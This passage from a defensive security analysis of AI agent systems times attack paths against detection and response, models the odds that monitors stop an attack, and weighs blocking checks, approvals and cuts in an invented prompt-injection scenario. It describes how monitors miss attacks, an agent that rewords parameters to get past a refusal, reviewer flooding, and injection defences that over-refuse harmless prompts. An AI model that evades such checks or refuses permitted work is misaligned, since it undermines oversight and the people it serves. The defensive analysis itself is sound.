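The count is still useful to an assessor, especially for comparing two versions of one design in the same unit. Suppose the company behind the mail assistant adds a program that checks the origin of each task before the worker accepts it. If every path to the document server now runs through that program, the count rises by one because an attacker has another check to get past. The assessor then only needs to find out how often attackers get past it.

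Counting steps can also reveal single-step failures, where one mistake lets an attacker reach the goal. For this purpose, it helps to count only the steps that might stop an attacker. In the AgentCore attack described earlier, only the first injection could have failed, however many requests followed it, so the path's length was one. From that count, a customer would have known to fix the role first.

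The third use is setting time budgets. If a path needs at least six tool calls and no call takes less than five seconds, an attacker can't finish in under 30 seconds. This is only a lower limit, but it can rule out a plan that is too slow. The person on duty in the mail assistant example needs 15 minutes from the attacker's first visible action to the suspension of the account. The company would have to add 180 tool calls to the path to gain that much time from calls alone, but could gain it in one step by making new scripts wait for a person's approval.

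### Where it misleads

Steps of the same kind can differ greatly in difficulty. The best run in AISI's original study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the researchers equated with about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. That is an average of about 16 minutes per step, compared with about 48 minutes for the other ten. A company that removed five of the easy steps from its network would lose much less protection than one that removed five of the hard ones, even though both paths would be five steps shorter.

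A step count also covers only the paths someone has identified. Before AISI's engineers tested their own platform and found a five-step attack path, they would presumably have said that none existed. They considered the path understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review was unlikely to find it.

Even a network built for measurement can contain an unplanned shortcut. Zorz reports that a router configuration error on the Zero Energy network let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first taking over the outer computers, which the designers had meant to be necessary. A step count based on the design would have included steps that the models could skip.

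Looking for missing edges has become cheaper. One model found the five-step path on AISI's platform for less than £150, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 in tokens, though the engineers' time cost more. Models that read the source code reported the most serious flaws, but many of these were harmless or impossible to exploit, and experienced staff had to sort through them. Models that probed the running system gave fewer but better results. For a company with a test copy of its agent system, this kind of probing seems a better use of money than counting steps more precisely on an incomplete graph.

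The last problem arises when people are judged by the count. Suppose management tells the mail assistant's designers to raise the number of trust-boundary crossings on the way to the document server from three to four. The designers could do this by adding an agent that passes every task unchanged from the assistant to the worker. That would delay the attacker by a few seconds, and it might even help the attack, as a handoff did with some models in the fellow-agent tests. Restricting the worker to fetching named files would stop the attack, but it wouldn't raise the number of crossings.

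A defender can check whether a step is empty by removing it from a test copy of the system and repeating the attack. If the attacker succeeds as often and as quickly as before, and the logs lose no information a defender could have used, the step shouldn't count toward the path's length.

### What to report beside the count

Six items would let a reader judge an attack path without knowing how the analyst counted its steps. The figures in this mail assistant example are invented.

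| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Run scripts of the attacker's choice on the document server, starting with the ability to send one email |
| Unit and count | Three trust-boundary crossings |
| Odds | 4 of 200 test emails reached the goal, with one try each; 9 of 50 attackers did when allowed ten tries |
| Time | Two minutes from reading to goal in the fastest run, five in the median successful run |
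| Observable events | One before the goal, the delegated task, if the company logs it; otherwise none |
| Impact | The attacker can copy, change or delete every file the worker's account can reach; backups can restore changed files but can't recall copied ones |

The odds of a successful attack need the most care. They should be measured over whole runs, not separate tests of each step, and reported with the number of attempts, because success rose so much between the first and fifteenth rounds in Jain and colleagues' benchmark. The number of attempts matters even more when no attack succeeds. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 attempts, it could be as high as 14%.

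It also makes sense to list the fastest path and the path most likely to succeed separately when they differ, and to say which parts of the system the graph leaves out. For example, if the analyst never examined the assistant's memory, readers should know that before relying on a count of three steps.

Finally, the report should name the models involved and the date of the test. An assessor who had tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no successful attacks. That result would have become obsolete when GPT-6 Astra was released, even if the network had not changed.

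## Monitoring and response in the time available

A company that has timed its fastest attack path can compare that time with how long it takes to detect and stop an attack. *Time-based security explained* (Winn Schwartau, 1998) builds a method on this comparison. The comparison shows which actions need a check before they run and which can be reviewed afterward.

### Protection, detection and response

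In a later article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau writes the rule as P > D + R, where P is the protection time (how long the defences hold an attacker up), D is the detection time and R is the response time. A jewellery shop's window has a P of about zero because one hammer blow breaks it. If the alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, the thieves have 121 seconds inside. Schwartau argues that nobody knows P for a computer network, so it is safest to set it to zero there too and treat D + R as the time an attacker has to do damage. In the article's network example, detection takes 10 seconds, and alerting someone, getting them to a keyboard and fixing the problem takes another nine minutes.

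A company can measure how long attacks on its own agents take by running test attacks. Path B from the earlier example takes 50 seconds on average. If the alarm takes 30 seconds and the response takes five minutes, the total (D + R) is 330 seconds, so an average attack finishes 280 seconds before the response does. Even an instant alarm would not help, because the response alone takes six times as long as the attack.

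Some attacks can finish within D + R even when the average time is longer. Path A takes 720 seconds on average, more than twice D + R, but 27% of attackers would complete it within 330 seconds. Path C always takes at least an hour because of the employee's approval. The rule should therefore use the fastest plausible time, or the chance that an attack lasts longer than D + R.

P also has to start at the first event the company can detect. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about guarded buildings, because an intruder nobody has noticed can take as long as they like over each task. Similarly, if an attacker's text sits in a mailbox for a week and no monitor examines the mailbox, that week adds nothing to P.

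### The last useful alarm

Rivera and colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear laboratory, describe how analysts find the critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm still leaves enough time to respond. The analyst adds up task times backwards from the end of the attack until the total exceeds the response time, and counts only detection at or before that point.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise, applies the method to an eight-task attack on a reactor site. The guards need 146 seconds to respond. The critical detection point is the fourth task, which leaves the intruder with 164 seconds of work. The exercise's detection figures would give the guards a 78% chance of arriving in time if the times were exact. The exercise's model gives 54%, because the times vary and the 18-second margin is often too small.

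Cutting the response time to 90 seconds raises the chance to 88%, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99%. An extra fence sensor then leaves it at 99%. The sensor might have helped more if it had been added first, but the exercise shows that a company can greatly improve its odds without buying another detector.

For the mail assistant, the critical event is the delegated task, which appears in the log about two minutes before the attacker's script runs. The company needs fifteen minutes to detect and respond, so even with an alarm on that task, it can't stop the script in time unless the script has to wait for approval from a person or an automated check.

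### The chance of stopping an attack

Suppose an attack has n steps, the monitor notices each step with probability d, and the response takes effect L steps after the one that raised the alarm. An alarm at step k stops the attack at step k + L, which is soon enough only if k + L is no more than n. The useful alarms are therefore those at the first n − L steps. The attacker gets past all of them with probability (1 − d)^(n − L), so the chance of stopping the attack is

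1 − (1 − d)^(n − L) if n is greater than L, and otherwise zero.

When L is 0, each step runs only after its check finishes, so even an alarm at the last step comes in time. The table uses d = 0.2.

| Steps in the attack | L = 0 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 59% | 36% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 83% | 67% |

Response delay matters far more on short paths. Cutting the delay from L = 2 steps to L = 0 raises the chance of stopping a four-step attack by 23 percentage points, compared with only six for a ten-step attack. Doubling the per-step detection probability d to 0.4 while keeping L = 2 would help about as much against the four-step attack, raising the chance of stopping it from 36% to 64%. If the number of steps n is no greater than L, the response comes too late to stop the attack, even if the monitor detects every step.

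L is the delay, D + R, divided by the time a step takes. Path B has only four steps, averaging 12.5 seconds each, and a 330-second delay is long enough for about 27. The attack on Hugging Face took an action every 22 seconds, so the same delay would have covered 15 of its 17,600 actions. By the formula, a monitor that noticed one action in a thousand would almost certainly have stopped that attack early. The attack lasted four and a half days, so the formula's assumptions probably didn't hold there.

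The main assumption is that detection at each step is independent of detection at the others. If 20% of attacks are visible at every step and the other 80% at none, d is still 0.2 on average, but the chance of stopping a ten-step attack with L = 2 is 20% instead of 83%. This could easily happen when one model judges every step, because text that gets past it once may keep getting past it.

The formula also treats all steps as equally noticeable. If they aren't, the analyst can multiply the chances of missing each of the first n − L steps and subtract the product from 1, as Rivera and colleagues do. They warn that results can depend on how finely an analyst divides the tasks. Here, splitting each of the four steps into two log entries, with d and L unchanged, would raise the answer from 36% to 74% without changing the system.

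### Blocking and later review

If the fastest path takes less time than D + R, the company needs a blocking check before the decisive action. If it takes comfortably longer, someone can review the logs afterwards and still act in time.

However, a blocking check on one action has only one chance to stop an attack. A classifier that recognises one harmful script in five would stop only 20% of attacks if it checked nothing else. A fixed rule is therefore better than a classifier's judgement at the decisive action. For example, the harness could refuse to run any new script for a task that began with an outside email.

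Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe a system that checks for harm after each tool call and, if it finds any, has the agent contain the damage and repair it. They gave a coding agent harmful tasks, most of which took only one or two steps. On average the system needed 6.9 seconds to recognise an incident and 10.5 seconds to respond, while the agent's own work took 10.2 seconds. The system detected nearly all the incidents, but in 18 of the 25 task categories the agent couldn't undo the harm, for instance because it had already posted a sensitive file online. In those cases the system could only write a rule to prevent similar incidents.

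AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions. That seems risky during an injection attack, because the agent's judgment may already be based on the attacker's description of those actions. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second check.

Later review depends on well-timed alarms. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured alarm timing using records of coding agents that begin an ordinary task and then do something harmful at a marked step. It counted an alarm as early if it came at that step or within the next three. The results below come from 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones.

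| Detector | Harmful runs flagged | Share of those flagged early | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 847 fixed text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 89% | 5.6% |

The two detectors flag similar shares of harmful runs, but most of the pattern detector's alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, and their timing was no better than chance. The other detector, GPT-4.1-mini, did worst on privilege escalation, the type of attack that matters most for full compromise, where 72% of the runs it flagged had premature alarms. An alarm right after the first harmful step may still be too late, since three more steps would finish a four-step attack. Other models wrote the test runs, and a current judge might well do better than GPT-4.1-mini, which is now old.

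A blocking check can also go out of date before the action runs. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies browser agents that choose a button on a page that changes before they click, so the click does something else. The mail assistant would have this problem if someone could edit a script after a reviewer approved it but before the worker ran it. The approval should therefore cover the script's exact contents, and any change to them should cancel the approval.

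### Single calls and whole sequences

Checking a single call is enough when that call is dangerous in itself, such as one that deletes a company's backups. Other calls, as in tool chaining, are harmful only because of what came before. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose maintenance instructions are to read a value from a file and copy it into an internet address record. Both calls are routine, but the value is the server's access key, and whoever controls the internet domain can read it.

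AGATE, a defence from September 2026, connects such calls by running inside the harness and keeping records from one call to the next. It makes two main checks:

- Authority: has the company or an authorised user allowed this action? Permission can come only from the company's settings or from an approval that the harness itself recorded. An email claiming that a manager has approved a refund has no effect. Each approval applies to one session and one exact set of parameters, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.
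- Data origin: does the call send information somewhere it shouldn't go? AGATE stores fingerprints of short pieces of the text an agent reads, then looks for matches in what the agent tries to send.

AGATE makes these decisions without a language model, so an attacker can't change them with persuasive text. Its protection still depends heavily on its settings. If the company had said only that the worker may run scripts, the authority check would pass the attacker's script too. The 30-minute limit wouldn't help against a two-minute attack either, but requiring approval for each exact script would.

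The evidence for AGATE is still thin. In tests on 12 business tasks, such as paying refunds, its authority check refused five requests when the settings allowed 22 tools and eleven requests when they allowed none. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that each refusal prevented an attack. Earlier runs compared two harnesses, but they can't show how much blocking helped because an instruction carrying the test content reached only the first. The agent made the targeted business call in all 12 tasks on the first harness, where AGATE could only record events, and in two tasks on the second, where it could block them.

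One of those two calls was a real bypass. The attacker had planted a false approval for permanently deleting mail in a simulated mailbox. AGATE refused a call because of where its data came from, the agent reworded the parameters, and a later deletion request went through. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for other ways to finish a task after a refusal. A harness could treat the first refusal as an alarm and pause the task, so that the agent can't try again before someone reviews it.

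Data tracking also interferes with legitimate work. AGATE blocked at least one call in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks. Of the eight blocked calls, five involved ordinary reuse of a file's contents and two involved files that merely shared a name. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result, or how long the checks delay a running agent.

Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor watching a single agent may have detailed records of only a small part of the path, while one watching the whole system may have only coarse logs. For the mail assistant, it would be sensible to track the origin and authority of tasks sent to the worker and use simple rules for everything else.

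### What checks cost

A blocking check delays every call it covers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a small model that decides whether to run a call, refuse it or ask a person. The model takes 1.57 seconds per call, while the agent's own step takes 3.75 seconds. If the mail assistant made 200 calls in a morning, checking all of them would add just over five minutes. Checking only the two that run scripts would add about three seconds. Xiao and colleagues' checks made harmless tasks take 40–44% longer.

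False alarms are a bigger problem when real attacks are rare. Felicia and colleagues calculate that if 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of their model judge's alarms would be real. Few companies would see attacks nearly that often. If one run in a thousand were harmful, only about one alarm in 60 would be real. A company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would get 56 false alarms. If each one automatically paused an agent, employees would soon ask for the monitor to be removed.

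Human approval also weakens with repetition. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test described by the software blog Hyrax, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic classifier caught 937. The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

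In the formula, d therefore falls as the number of checks rises. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a budget, and each request uses some of it. An attacker could exploit that by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one. Turan modelled such flooding but has not yet tested it on people.

The classifier's 89% figure comes from a fixed set of commands, though. Attackers who adapt, as Rehberger did against the same Claude Code mode, may get past it more often.

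Better approval requests would help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Approving a plan protects against injection only if the harness keeps the agent to that plan, since the attacker's text may arrive after the approval.

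Training a model to resist injection avoids most of these delays, but it can make the model worse at ordinary tasks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, March 2026) tested three such defences on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents had 97 harmless tasks of up to ten steps each, and some tool results contained phrases that looked like attacks. The last two columns come from separate tests with single prompts.

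| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless prompts refused | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% | 18.0% |
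| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% | 6.6% |

When an agent didn't complete a task, it had run out of steps. SecAlign raised the share of tasks that timed out on Mistral from 49.5% to 99%. The paper's abstract compares that 99% with a baseline of 13%, but that baseline is for Llama 3. The agents' first actions failed before any outside text had been read, so the defences had damaged basic tool use as well as making the models more cautious. Agents sometimes recovered from these early failures. With StruQ, Llama 3 got its first action wrong 77% of the time and still completed 80% of its tasks.

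In Li and Zhao's tests, Meta SecAlign completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than undefended Llama 3, which doesn't fit their conclusion that current defences make multi-step agents "fundamentally unreliable". The comparison isn't exact because Meta SecAlign runs on the newer Llama 3.1. It also refused fewer attacks than undefended Llama 3.1, which refused 79.6%. Defences may reduce task completion less in much larger models. A company should test a defended model on its own tasks before using it, and count the tasks it no longer finishes as a drawback of the defence.

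### The order of response

When an alarm does come in time, the order of the response affects how much more the attacker can do:

1. Pause the agent and every agent it has delegated to, along with their queued tasks.
2. Revoke the credentials that any of them could use.
3. Quarantine their memory, and the shared files and messages they wrote.
4. Restore clean copies, test them and restart the agents.

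Pausing comes first because it is quick and easy to reverse if the alarm was false. The pause has to include agents further down the chain, since pausing the mail assistant would not stop a script that the worker had already accepted. This requires a record of which tasks each agent delegated and to which agents. Without that record, the company would have to pause every agent the mail assistant could reach.

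Pausing the agents does not disable credentials the attacker has already copied, as in the AgentCore attack. If there is any sign that credentials have left the system, the company should revoke them when it pauses the agents. It should also check that existing sessions have ended, because some temporary credentials keep working until they expire.

Quarantine moves the material to where no agent can read it but keeps it for investigators. Deleting it would destroy evidence of how the attack began, and leaving it in place could restart the attack. AGATE does part of this in advance by holding changes to protected memory files as drafts until an operator accepts them. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could still change the same files another way, such as by running a command.

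Restoring the system takes the longest. According to Yang and colleagues, the company has to trace everything the attack left behind, including newly created agents, withdraw any authority they inherited, and then verify that the system is safe. The backup must be older than the planted text, which may have arrived days before the alarm. A good final test is to repeat the attack on a copy of the restored system.

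Only the first two parts of the response need to happen within the time the fastest path allows, and a program can do both. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) found that even a slow model could analyse a five-minute window of logs in under two minutes, and notes that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time. Schwartau recommends that management agree in advance on the reaction to each alarm, so that the person on duty can act first and call afterwards. For the mail assistant, the company could decide now that any script from an outside request pauses both agents. An automatic pause could cut the response from ten minutes to ten seconds, but the alarm would still take five minutes and the attack only two, so the company would have to shorten the alarm time as well.

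### Removing fast paths

If the company can't respond quickly enough, it can block the attack paths instead. A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no route from the attacker's starting position to the goal. On a graph where each step depends on only one earlier position, standard algorithms find the smallest cut quickly. Its size equals the largest number of paths that share no edges, so stopping an attacker who has three such paths requires removing at least three edges. The analyst can also give each edge a weight, such as the amount of work the company would lose by removing it, and look for the cut with the smallest total weight.

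Suppose the mail assistant's system has three paths to the document server, with these invented times from the first logged event to the attacker's script:

| Path | Fastest time |
|---|---|
| Outside mail, assistant, worker, server | 2 minutes |
| Shared folder, worker, server | 4 minutes |
| Outside mail, assistant's memory, next morning's session, worker, server | 5 hours |

If the harness stops the assistant from passing tasks to the worker while it is handling outside mail, the first path disappears. The fastest remaining path takes four minutes, still far less than the company's fifteen. If the company also closes the shared folder to outsiders, the fastest path takes five hours, and the person on duty has time to respond to an alarm. The third path remains after both changes, but later review is then good enough for it.

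All three paths also depend on one edge, the worker's permission to run scripts on the server, so removing that permission closes all of them. Narrower credentials, such as ones that let the worker read only named files, are often the least disruptive way to cut an edge because they can block the attacker's use of it while preserving the company's.

Another way to make a cut is to keep untrusted text away from the agent that has authority. For example, ordinary software could pass the worker only a file name from a fixed list. An attacker could then at most make the assistant choose the wrong price list, but a fixed list wouldn't suit a company whose customers make more varied requests.

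If some outside requests need new scripts, the company can add delay at the last step, as in the Sandia exercise. Holding each new script for 20 minutes would lengthen the fastest attack from two minutes to 22, seven minutes more than the company needs. The delay helps only if the delegated task raises an alarm, because otherwise the attacker can wait it out.

The analyst has to recalculate the fastest path after every change, because it may still run through the part that improved least, as it did after the control-system upgrade. Closing one route can also make others more important. When Zhang and colleagues narrowed what agents could execute in one OpenClaw deployment, the number of attack chains that reached their goal by reading data rose from three to eight. They didn't follow the same attacks before and after, so the rise may not mean that attacks shifted from execution to reading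 data.

The new calculation should include paths that the change makes worthwhile. Once the worker can't run scripts, an attacker would look for something else that can. If the worker may still save files to a folder from which a nightly maintenance program runs scripts, the path to the document server is open again, and its fastest time depends on how soon before the nightly run the attacker's email arrives.
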